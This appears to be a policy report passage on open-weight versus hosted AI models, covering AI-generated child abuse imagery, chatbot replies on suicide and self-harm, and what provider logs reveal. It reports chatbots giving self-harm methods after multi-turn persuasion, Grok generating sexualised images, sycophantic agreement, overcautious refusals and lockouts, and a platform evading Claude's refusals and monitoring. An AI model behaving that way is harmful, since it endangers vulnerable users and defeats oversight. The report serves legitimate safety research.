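| 3,443 | 2025 | The videos included in the 8,029, compared with 13 videos in 2024 |
| 82 | 2025 | Additional AI-generated items that are illegal in the UK without being photorealistic, such as cartoons |
| 491 | 2025 | Reports that contained realistic AI-generated CSAM, compared with 193 in 2024 |
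| 6,310 | January to June 2026 | Still images only, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025 |
| 420 | January to June 2026 | Reports from children about sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025 |

The first three numbers come from the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The IWF's earlier *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) gives 3,440 videos instead of 3,443, and many news stories still use that figure. The number of reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The figures of 491 reports and 8,029 items are compatible because one report can contain many images.

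The IWF (2026) also reported finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the number as 6,310. That figure excludes videos, so comparing it with the 8,029 would wrongly suggest that the total for 2026 was still behind. The last row of the table covers all kinds of fakery, including ordinary photo editing, as CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes.

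The increase in videos is the clearest change. The percentage increase, more than 26,000%, is not very informative because the starting figure was only 13, but thousands of realistic videos in one year is a serious development. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe category under British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

The number of still images has changed less steadily. The IWF describes the 8,029 items as a 14% increase on 2024, which implies about 7,040 items that year, nearly all of them stills. If the IWF's definitions stayed the same, the number of stills fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose sharply in 2026. The count for the first half of 2026 would be lower than for all of 2024, but the monthly rate would be nearly twice as high.

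AI-generated material is still a small part of what the hotline handles. It dealt with more than 300,000 reports containing CSAM in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* (2026), so fewer than one in 600 involved realistic AI imagery.

None of these numbers measures how much of this material people produce. The IWF can count only what its analysts find or others report, and it acknowledges that a substantial share is on private devices and in encrypted exchanges that it cannot see. Finding one large collection or spending more time searching can raise a year's total. Some images are also so realistic that analysts know they are synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. If they don't recognise the child, they might count the image as a real photograph.

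The counts also don't show which model made each image. An image file sometimes contains metadata identifying the software that made it, but people can remove this. The IWF therefore has no breakdown of the 8,029 items by open-weight and hosted models, and nobody can use that total to measure the effect of open release.

### Whether offenders prefer local copies

The case against open-weight image models depends on observations of offenders. The IWF writes that open-source systems remain "the tool of choice" for generating CSAM because they run on the offender's own device and accept any prompt without meaningful moderation. Its analysts have seen dark-web users warn one another against cloud services, including xAI's Grok, for fear that a company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services to generate CSAM.

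Casper and colleagues similarly claim that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic CSAM. Their claim is not fully independent evidence, because they rely chiefly on a 2024 report by the IWF and on the deepfake study by Hawkins and colleagues, which found no models designed for photorealistic images of minors. When Casper repeated the claim in a talk, he credited it to the IWF. Creţu and colleagues also cite the IWF when they describe what offenders use.

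*Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-safety organisation Thorn, found that people were using models and techniques from the open-source community to produce child sexual abuse material. This finding does not show that offenders preferred open models to hosted ones.

The IWF's evidence is good on what it directly observed. Few organisations are legally allowed to examine this material, the IWF's analysts have followed the subject since early 2023, and offenders talking among themselves have little reason to lie about which tools they trust. Their explanation is also plausible, since using a local copy avoids creating records that could lead to an arrest.

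But the IWF describes attitudes to cloud services in particular dark-web communities, whose members care more than most people about anonymity. A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate with an app is unlikely to post about it there. In the South Korean deepfake crisis of 2024, which affected more than 200 schools, universities and even the military, more than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. Researchers would learn little about which tools these teenagers choose by surveying dark-web forums.

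It is therefore reasonable to think that committed, technically capable offenders prefer local copies, but the evidence doesn't establish what share of all AI-generated CSAM comes from such copies. The term "hosted" also covers very different services. A website that sells digitally undressed pictures of real people may run an open-weight model on its servers, so its owner may depend on the release of weights that its customers never handle.

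### The Grok case

In the winter of 2025–26, Grok, a hosted chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users generate sexually explicit images of women and minors, according to CBS News. In December, Copyleaks, which makes tools for detecting AI-generated content, estimated that Grok was producing "roughly one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute".

At that rate, Grok would have produced about 1,440 such images a day, but the estimate isn't comparable with the IWF's counts. It covered adults as well as children, and not every sexualised image of a child meets the legal definition of CSAM. It also measures one service's output, whereas the IWF counts what its analysts found and assessed. The two sets of figures aren't enough to determine whether Grok or local models did more harm.

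The case shows that keeping a model on a server is not enough to prevent this abuse. xAI could have checked every request and every picture, but its safeguards didn't stop these images. Hosting may even have increased the number of people involved, because a chatbot requires no installation or powerful computer. People who would never have looked for a model to download can make sexual images with a badly moderated hosted service.

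The response was quicker than any that was possible against a local copy of a model. The European Union said it was monitoring the steps taken by X, Musk's social network. California's attorney general opened an investigation in mid-January, and the next day xAI announced measures to stop users from creating pictures of people in minimal clothing. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, according to a letter described in an NBC News story cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). xAI could change the service for every user at once, and regulators knew whom to hold responsible, though the company's announcement doesn't prove that its measures worked.

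Outsiders played an important part in exposing both the Grok failure and the CSAM in LAION-5B. They could examine LAION-5B because the dataset was public. If a company keeps its training data secret, outside researchers can't check it for CSAM in the same way. Allowing such checks is a real advantage of publishing training data, but publishing only a model's weights doesn't allow them.

When someone makes CSAM on a local copy, other people usually learn of it only if the pictures surface or the police examine the device. Investigators can then remove the pictures they find, trace the people responsible and protect the children. In Britain, police arrest nearly 1,000 people a month over online child sexual abuse of all kinds, according to the National Crime Agency. But neither arresting someone nor removing a picture disables the other copies of the model. With Grok, a single company could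 at least reduce what all users were able to make.

### Keeping the ability out of a model

Child-safety organisations want developers to act before anyone can misuse a model, first by checking training images against lists of known CSAM. Because models can combine subjects from separate images, Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human also recommend removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Google and Meta are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

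A developer could separate the two subjects by removing the sexual content instead. This is difficult because a filter needs a clear rule, and people disagree about what counts as sexually explicit. The developer of one popular open-weight image model trained a later version without the pictures that its software rated most explicit, but researchers found that this version could still produce sexual images. Another team removed all pictures of people and then couldn't get the model to depict anyone using ordinary prompts. However, few people would want an image generator that can't depict people.

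Creţu and colleagues tested removing pictures of children from a dataset. They first compared more than 20 automated ways of finding these pictures, including software that reads captions and software that estimates ages from faces. The best method found 94% of them. In a dataset of billions of pictures, the 6% it missed could amount to millions of pictures of children.

The researchers then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. Testing whether the models could produce CSAM would have been illegal and wrong, so they used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. Like CSAM, this combines a child with something that a model can learn from pictures of adults. Human raters judged whether each picture showed what the researchers had asked for.

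Filtering children out of the training data made the combination only slightly harder to produce. A user needed a few more attempts than with an unfiltered model, although the children in the pictures looked older. Fine-tuning on pictures of children removed most of this difference, and could even enable a model to depict children when its original training data had contained none. The researchers concluded that current filtering methods offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones.

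They also proposed a way to judge any such defence, by the total time that a misuser would need:

total time = *t*₁ + *t*₂ × *Q*

Here *t*₁ is the time needed to alter the model, *t*₂ the time needed to make and check one picture, and *Q* the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success. A developer might call the model secure if the total exceeded, say, 20 years.

Customers of a hosted service usually can't alter its model, so *t*₁ is zero and the defence has to make *Q* very large. With a local copy, a misuser can alter the model until *Q* is small, which leaves only *t*₁ as protection. Creţu and colleagues therefore suggest, much as Harris did, that altering an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Existing image models fall far short of this standard.

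This is a much worse result than O'Brien and colleagues had with biology, where an attacker would need specialist documents to restore what the filter removed. Filtering is a weak defence here because almost anyone can replace the removed images with ordinary pictures of children, and an image model needs relatively few to learn what children look like.

The experiment tested glasses, which are a simple addition to a picture, and a model might find a more complicated combination harder. The researchers also trained their models on much smaller datasets than commercial developers use. These differences could change how many attempts a user needs, but they are unlikely to make the defence effective on a local copy, because the user could still fine-tune it.

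Filtering out children also makes models worse for other users. The filtered models were worse at depicting related things, such as playgrounds, and less likely to show young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". A hosted provider might accept this loss of quality for one more layer of protection, but in an open-weight model the filtering provides very little protection against a determined misuser.

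### Legal limits on testing

OpenAI could attack its own gpt-oss model to find out how much it might help with biological weapons, but a developer can't do the equivalent for CSAM because a successful test would produce illegal images. Substitutes such as the child with glasses avoid this problem, but they don't measure exactly what researchers want to know.

The British government has moved to let designated bodies test whether AI models can generate child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has offered to serve as an independent auditor before and after launch, and wants such tests to be compulsory for developers. Testing could help most with hosted models, because their providers can fix whatever the testers find. For an open-weight model, the test has to come before release and include fine-tuned versions like those that offenders exchange.

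## Self-harm content from text models

Researchers can test a text model by asking it about suicide or self-injury and grading its answers, whereas they can seldom test an image model for CSAM without breaking the law. Several teams have tested text models this way since 2024, but nearly all of them used hosted chatbots, so more is known about what moderation fails to stop than about how models answer without it.

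### Information, tailoring and encouragement

A text model can do harm by giving someone specific information about ways to injure or kill themselves, tailoring it to them, and encouraging them over a long conversation.

The information is seldom secret. Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that search engines such as Bing could supply information similar to the chatbots', though some did so more readily than others. The outlet's test was small, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has studied search engines more closely.

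Unlike a web page, a chatbot can use personal details from the conversation to tailor its answer to one person. Schoene and Canca (2025) found in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'* that two products did this. Tailoring matters because someone who has to search, compare sources and work out what applies to them has more time to reconsider or be interrupted. The researchers accept that people can find the same information elsewhere, but Canca argues in Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI's handling of suicide-related questions* that "there is merit in delaying the information" because self-harm can be impulsive.

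A chatbot answers every message at any hour, whereas a web page that promotes suicide can't reply to its reader. If the chatbot tends to agree with its user, as GPT-4o did after OpenAI's 2025 update, it may agree with that person's despairing thoughts. People on an online forum can also tailor advice and encourage one another, but only when someone is there and willing. Most major chatbots now also remember earlier conversations. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, warn that a system that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks can deepen the teenager's dependence on it.

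Encouragement is the hardest of these harms to test because it may develop over months, while most studies use a single question or one short conversation. Much of the public evidence comes from court cases that rely on chat logs, such as the suit that the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed against OpenAI. The studies below mainly measure whether a chatbot gives information.

### Tests of hosted chatbots

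Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, led a study published in August 2025. His team wrote 30 questions about suicide, and 13 clinicians sorted them into five levels of risk. In 2024, the team asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times per model, for a total of 9,000 responses. They called a response direct if it answered the question, and indirect if the chatbot declined or only referred the user to a hotline.

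ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not directly answer any of the suicide questions in the highest risk category. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions. But the chatbots barely distinguished between the intermediate risk levels. ChatGPT directly answered 78% of high-risk questions, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%, according to Live Science. Across all the questions, Gemini was much less likely than ChatGPT to answer directly (odds ratio 0.09), according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions*.

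A direct answer isn't necessarily harmful. Some of the low-risk questions were about how to help a friend, and a chatbot that refuses to answer those fails the person who asked. The study didn't grade the quality of the answers, so the 78% is not a rate of harm. McBain's team was still particularly concerned that ChatGPT and Claude answered questions about lethality.

Live Science then tried some of the questions on newer versions. Gemini answered one from the highest risk category without offering any support service. ChatGPT answered another after two high-risk questions that led up to it. The website flagged and removed the user's question as a possible breach of the rules, but the chatbot still gave a detailed reply. McBain said he could "walk a chatbot down a certain line of thought" to get responses that a single question wouldn't.

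Newer models haven't steadily improved. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) repeats the 30-question test on three successive OpenAI models. On high-risk questions, GPT-5 gave direct answers 34% of the time, GPT-5.1 79% and GPT-5.2 56%. In another test, their rates of harmful responses to prompts about suicide and self-harm were 12%, 44% and 29%. The study also found that Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health, did far better than all three. The study appears to come from Ash's developer, so that comparison needs independent confirmation, though the developer had less reason to favour one OpenAI model over another.

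Schoene and Canca of Northeastern University tested whether a user could talk a chatbot out of a refusal. They wrote two series of messages, one about self-harm and one about suicide, and tried both on six products. Each series began with a clear statement that the user intended to harm themselves. Later messages gave a different reason for asking but never withdrew that statement.

Of the six products, Perplexity, Gemini, Claude and the paid version of ChatGPT eventually gave information about self-harm that the researchers counted as a failure. Only Perplexity and the paid version of ChatGPT also failed the suicide test. Pi and the free version of ChatGPT refused in both tests. These results are more mixed than Schoene's remark in the university's article that "every single guardrail was overridden". The failures also differed in severity. Claude gave general academic information without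 explicit methods, while Perplexity and the paid version of ChatGPT gave detailed instructions. A doctor confirmed that some of the information could lead to death.

These were a few conversations conducted by hand, so they show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens. A counsellor who heard someone say they wanted to die would stay cautious even if the person changed the subject, but the failing products did not.

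The audit by Steel and colleagues, published by the Media Ecosystem Observatory at McGill University, is larger and more recent. In May and June 2026, the team used one AI model to attack ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI in conversations of up to 20 turns, and another to judge the replies. They tested each product's consumer website and, except for Meta AI, its API. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was specific and convincing.

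In the audit, 145 of 420 attacks succeeded, or 35%. The rate ranged from under 2% for Claude's API to about two-thirds for Gemini's website. These rates combine six kinds of harm, including self-harm, terrorism, hatred and sexual deepfakes. The self-harm tests aimed to obtain methods for a user who appeared to be a teenager and to get the chatbot to encourage disordered eating. The audit's figures imply that about 16 of the 84 self-harm attacks succeeded, or 19%.

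| System | Self-harm result in the 2026 audit |
|---|---|
| Meta AI, website | No successes in 12 attacks, and a filter blocked 10 of them outright |
| Claude, website | Refused throughout |
| Gemini, API, older model | 10 successes in 12 attacks |
| Gemini, API, newer model | 4 successes in 12 attacks |

The older Gemini model appears in the table for comparison, but the auditors left its results out of the totals.

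The attacking model imitated a determined user who knows something about getting past safeguards, so the results don't show what a person in distress would usually receive. Repeated attacks with the same aim had mixed results in 27% of the combinations tested, with at least one success and at least one failure. The team used Claude to help write code and draft the report, a possible source of bias because Claude did well, but the models that judged the replies came from a company outside the audit.

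### Open-weight and altered models

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) compare open-weight and closed models more directly in *Between Help and Harm*. They collected about 2,000 messages from public mental-health datasets and sent each one three times to five models, two of which have published weights. An AI judge scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and people with experience of mental illness had helped to write. The table gives the share of replies that scored 1 for the 139 messages about self-harm and the 380 about suicidal thoughts.

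| Model | Weights published? | Harmful replies, self-harm | Harmful replies, suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | No | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | No | 17.5% | 6.4% |

The worst model by far was closed, and one of the open-weight models did about as well as the best closed one. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety work matters more than whether the model is open. GPT-4o-mini graded all the replies, including its own, but it gave its own the lowest average score of the five models. Its scores were within one point of human experts' scores 84% of the time, compared with 95% between the experts themselves, so small differences between models may not mean much.

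Many failures occurred because the models didn't recognise a crisis. They usually responded well when someone openly described their distress, but did worse when a person asked an indirect or factual question. In one case, GPT-4o-mini interpreted a message that may have been about suicide as being about leaving a job, and offered practical help. Refusal training can't prevent a mistake like this, because the model doesn't recognise the message as something it should refuse.

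The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models in *The Safety Divide*. The report is sometimes relevant to arguments about open weights in general, but it contains little about self-harm. The requests it describes concern antisemitism, weapons and explosives, and self-harm appears only in a list of keywords for scoring the replies. Even on the subjects it covers, the report doesn't show that closed models are always safer. GPT-4o scored 0.94 out of 1 for its safeguards, but the newer GPT-5 scored 0.75, below the 0.84 of Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4.

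Researchers have measured how unaltered models reply to single messages about self-harm. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used the Llama model through a hosting company, not on their own computer. A local copy of the same weights should behave similarly, but this is an inference that depends on the settings and any filter the host used.

None of these studies tested a model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed. The claim that such a model would readily discuss methods of self-harm is also an inference, although a strong one. All 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tampered with became much more willing to answer harmful requests, and there is no obvious reason why self-harm would be an exception. It is less certain whether an altered model would also encourage a user to act. Removing refusals makes a model more compliant, so it might go along with a user's plan, but none of these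 studies measured this over a long conversation.

A person in crisis is unlikely to start fine-tuning a model, but they may already have an altered one that they downloaded months earlier to write fiction or avoid irritating refusals. A lack of moderation could therefore harm someone who never set out to remove a safeguard.

### What a host can change after a failure

Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' figures, in which an open-weight model did well, describe how models behave before anyone discovers and responds to a fault. They therefore don't show that access moderation is unimportant. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* notes that a consumer app may have ready-made crisis replies as well as filters. The provider can rewrite those replies for every user.

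Meta AI's filter stopped 10 of the 12 self-harm attacks in the 2026 audit before the model could answer. Meta offered no API at the time, so Steel and colleagues couldn't test the model alone, and the model might have refused some of those requests anyway. Claude's protection came mainly from the model itself, so a local copy of such a model would probably keep that protection until someone altered the model.

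A host can also show users where to get help, such as the American crisis line 988. Crisis resources appeared in 49 of the audit's 84 self-harm conversations, usually by the second turn. Claude's website offered them in 11 of 12 conversations, ChatGPT's in 6 and Gemini's in 5. In three of the 49 conversations, the chatbot gave harmful content as well as a crisis resource, so offering a resource isn't a substitute for refusing.

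A model can learn during training to offer such help, so a local copy may offer it too. However, Live Science reports that McBain's team found chatbots giving outdated information about support services. A host can correct a telephone number for all users, but a local copy will keep giving the old one unless its user updates the model.

Age checks depend even more on a provider. None of the four companies in the audit verifies users' ages at sign-up, but OpenAI and Meta now estimate age from behaviour and other signals, and restrict accounts that seem to belong to teenagers. The companies' disclosures don't include error rates for these estimates. Nobody checks the age of someone using a local copy of a model unless a parent or the software's maker has arranged it.

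After Google replaced the older Gemini model with the newer one, successful self-harm attacks through the API fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, and conversations that offered a crisis resource rose from 2 to 9. If the older model had been open-weight, existing copies would still have had the higher failure rate. But the update made Gemini worse in other ways. Successful attempts to obtain bullying messages aimed at children rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

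An update can spread a fault as well as a fix, as happened with GPT-4o. Providers also have to act on what they learn. Schoene and Canca reported their findings to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity and, according to Northeastern University, received only automated acknowledgements. In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations and announced improvements.

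### When refusals fail people

A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may be unsafe for someone who is thinking about it. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes a study in which only 4% of responses to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention advice. The review suggests developers may have made chatbots too cautious to help. GPT-4o-mini often replied that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help people needed. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues warn that such formulaic replies may discourage people from seeking help again.

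Strict filters can do the same. Meta AI, which resisted every self-harm attack in the audit, often stopped a conversation at a harmless opening message and locked the user out for 24 hours. Steel and colleagues didn't count wrongly blocked requests, so their results favour products that block too much. A lockout could be a serious failure for a frightened person with nobody else to talk to. Many people have few alternatives, since nearly half the world's population lives in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 people.

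This is one reason someone might prefer a local copy. They may want to describe suicidal thoughts without a company keeping a record, or without fear that an employer, a relative or the police will find out. McBain thinks a sense of anonymity already draws people to hosted chatbots, even though the conversations aren't anonymous to the provider. None of the studies here measured how many distressed people choose local models for privacy, and ADL mentions privacy mostly as a concern of businesses. Still, a service that alerted someone to every dark thought might drive away the people it was meant to protect.

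The view that adults should decide for themselves what a tool may say is harder to apply to self-harm content than to unpopular opinions. Canca argues that someone in a crisis may want something they would not want a day later. That is a good reason to withhold instructions, but not to refuse to talk. Running the model locally keeps the conversation private but doesn't make the model better at handling it. An unaltered copy may give the same formulaic refusals as a hosted model, and removing them doesn't train the model to recognise danger or offer useful support.

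## What logs reveal, and what is lost when a model runs locally

Someone who describes suicidal thoughts to a local copy can be sure that no company keeps a record. The same privacy makes it hard to find out what happened if the conversation goes badly. Post-hoc visibility is the ability to find out afterwards what people asked a system and what it answered. A provider that logs requests and replies has this ability for all its users, and it can use the logs in four ways:

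1. It can spot patterns across users. A request that looks harmless on its own may look different if 20 linked accounts have each asked for part of the same project.
2. It can reconstruct one case. After a death or a crime, the log shows what the person typed and how the model replied.
3. It can measure how common a harm is, by estimating what share of users or conversations it affects.
4. It can check that a fix worked, by comparing conversations before and after a change.

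A provider needs records tied to particular accounts to spot patterns or reconstruct a case, but it can usually measure a harm or check a fix using a sample of conversations with the names removed.

### What outsiders can learn about web search

These questions came up with search engines long before chatbots. The company that runs a search engine holds all the queries, but outsiders can test the engine without seeing its logs by typing queries and looking at the results.

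Ofcom's *Search engines can act as one-click gateways to self-harm and suicide content* (2024) summarises a test of this kind. The regulator commissioned the Network Contagion Research Institute to examine Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo! and AOL. The full study, *One Click Away* by Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues, used 30 search terms, ten each for suicide, eating disorders and self-injury without suicidal intent. Some were common phrases and others were coded terms that online communities use to avoid detection. In March 2023, the researchers entered the terms into the engines' web, image and video searches, using a browser with no history and a connection that appeared to come from Manchester. Two people independently classified each of the 37,647 results.

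Twenty-two percent of results linked directly to content that celebrated, glorified or gave instructions for self-injury, suicide or eating disorders. The share was 29% for eating disorders, 25% for self-injury and 12% for suicide. Harmful content made up 19% of the very first results. Another 22% led to help or educational material. Coded terms were six times more likely than ordinary ones to bring up harmful content.

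Half of the harmful results came from image searches, but that doesn't mean half of all image results were harmful. Jussim and colleagues left the engines' safe search off, so the figures don't describe what a child would see with it on. The two classifiers agreed on only 69% of the links before colleagues settled their disagreements, so the researchers call their percentages approximations.

A regulator can repeat such a test next year and see whether the results have improved, without reading anyone's search history. But the test can't measure how many people come across this content. The researchers chose the 30 terms, and only the search companies know how many people type them and which links they open.

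Similarly, the tests of chatbots' replies to questions about self-harm measure how a model answers, but not how many people ask. Outsiders can test an open-weight model at least as well as a hosted one, because its weights stay the same until someone changes them. But once people run the model locally, no company knows how many of them ask about suicide.

### Police requests for search records

Police can ask a search company for a suspect's search history. If they have no suspect, they can use a keyword warrant. They give the company a search term and a time period, and the company checks its records for everyone who searched for that term during that period.

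The Colorado Supreme Court considered a keyword warrant in *People v. Seymour* (2023). In 2020, an arson in Denver killed five members of a family. Police had no suspects, so they obtained a warrant for accounts that had searched for the address of the house in the 15 days before the fire. Google found 61 searches by eight accounts, and the police used these to identify a group of teenagers. The court held that Colorado's constitution protects people's privacy in their search history. It assumed that the warrant was defective because the police had no particular reason to suspect any of the account holders, but it allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith. It expressly declined to make a general ruling on keyword warrants.

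Pennsylvania's Supreme Court was less protective in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025). Police investigating a rape asked Google who had searched for the victim's name or address in the days before it. Someone had looked up the address twice within hours of the attack, which led police to the man a jury later convicted. The court upheld the conviction, but the justices disagreed about why. The lead opinion, which did not have a majority, said that people who use an ordinary search engine can't reasonably expect their searches to stay private, because the company tells them it collects and may share the data.

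In both cases, the police identified a suspect from a company's records. Chat logs could also be used this way, and they might reveal more than searches because people often tell a chatbot what they want and why. If either suspect had asked a local model the same question, the police could have found the question only by identifying the suspect another way and then examining the device.

### How Anthropic traced a network of biologists

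Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure shows how a provider can start from one request and find a group of users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company does not claim that the scientists meant harm. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate and erred on the side of caution because missing a real threat could have severe consequences.

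One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study how it might spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines. But the application made the project seem civilian even though the work would be done at a military research institute, so Anthropic's staff looked further.

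One platform gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform disguised the users' location by sending their traffic through the United States. It also used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider doesn't store the content of requests. Its developers had built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic could learn this because the developers also used Claude to help build the platform, through accounts without zero data retention.

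Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that had relayed the traffic. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers kept reaching Claude through partners that retained no data. Anthropic's records also showed that the ban had worked only briefly.

The other cases show how much depends on context. In one, a reseller had put more than a dozen unrelated customers behind a single account, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In two toxin cases, the filter let most of the work through by design because the same research could lead to painkillers. One of those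 researchers had asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. A filter that checks one message at a time can easily miss the significance of such a request.

For an analysis of AI-assisted hacking, Anthropic also examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The patterns it found challenge the traditional assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are.

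These are Anthropic's accounts of its own users, and outsiders can't check the logs. The company sells closed models, so it benefits when people see what a closed provider can detect. But the accounts include failures, such as the operator's quick return, that a company writing only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left out.

If the chikungunya researchers had used a local copy, no filter would have reported the first request and investigators would have had no accounts to link. Their work could still have come to light through published papers, funding records, inspections or informants. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have traditionally uncovered weapons programmes by examining recovered hardware and public sources. These methods usually take longer and work best when a programme has already produced something to find.

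Another case in the same report involved both hosted and local models. A subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can write an intelligence file on any phone number without requiring a court order. The finished system runs on local models, so it kept running after Anthropic banned the subscriber and ended Claude's help with the design. Anthropic knows about the local models only because the subscriber used Claude to build the software around them, and it cannot see whom the system has written files on since the ban.

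### Counting people in distress

Logs can also show that a problem is much larger than individual reports suggest. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is about 1.2 million people a week.

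The estimate doesn't show how many of these people attempted suicide, or whether ChatGPT helped or harmed them. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in the method could alter the figures considerably. For example, a detector that caught every real case but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else would report a rate of 0.15% when the true rate was about 0.05%. The estimate is still useful as a rough guide to scale, and no outside test of the chatbot could have produced it.

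OpenAI also used its data to check a fix. It estimated that a recent update had reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. The company set the standards and did the measuring, so this is not an independent result. Still, when a provider publishes such figures, regulators can question them and ask it to repeat the measurements.

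Nobody can make either estimate for local copies. A researcher could find that an open-weight model gives dangerous answers to half of a set of test questions, but not how many people in crisis had asked it anything similar. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from 2026, calls the evidence of how people use altered models anecdotal. Its examples include a few X users who said they made pornography with the models, a claim in a pro-ISIS chat room about researching explosives, and an exchange on a cybercrime forum. Each may be true, but they can't establish how common any of these uses is. People who boast online are also an unrepresentative sample, since other users may have good reasons to say nothing.

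### The logs in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, and in August they sued OpenAI. The case depends heavily on those conversations and on how the company's systems assessed them.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Over several months, the flags rose from two or three a week to more than 20. The parents allege that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, and replied in court that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides' counts come from the same record, so a court can examine the messages behind them and decide what they mean.

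A model running locally might have left some of this evidence. Many programs for running models save conversations on the device, so parents who could unlock it might find what the model had told their child, unless the child had deleted the history or turned it off. There would have been no moderation scores, because no company would have been checking the messages. Even if the parents could prove what the model wrote, they could not argue that its developer had seen the warning signs and failed to act.

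Logs are useful beyond one lawsuit because OpenAI could search them for other teenagers whose messages followed a similar course and change how ChatGPT responded to them. The developer of a local model would learn about a death only if somebody told it, and it would have no similar conversations to compare.

### What remains visible after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has a few sources of information, none of which includes the conversations themselves.

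Download counts are the easiest data to obtain. They show which models are popular and how quickly interest grows, but they don't count users. A company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees, while an automated system may download the same files every night. People can also share copies without returning to the original page. The number of altered models on public sites likewise measures supply rather than use. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with one popular technique to remove refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024, but many of these may have hardly any users.

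Researchers can also trace a model's origin. A fine-tuned model's weights usually remain similar to those of the model it came from, so a statistical comparison can reveal that the two are related. Casper and colleagues report that comparing two models takes little computation, but that mapping a whole platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, with perhaps thousands of new models arriving every day. Current methods also struggle with models made by merging several others, and with deliberate attempts to hide a model's origin. If police recovered a model used in a crime, tracing might show which release it came from, but not who else was using a copy.

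Watermarks are signals that developers add so that others can recognise a model or its output. In one type, the software that picks each token favours certain choices, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. Someone with a local copy can avoid this by using different software. Another type puts the signal in the weights, where it is harder to remove, but common changes such as fine-tuning the model or compressing it to fit a smaller computer can make the signal undetectable. Even a watermark that survives usually identifies only the model, not the person using it. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks, tracing or similar methods in the documentation of ten language-model families and six image or video models, although developers may use methods they don't describe.

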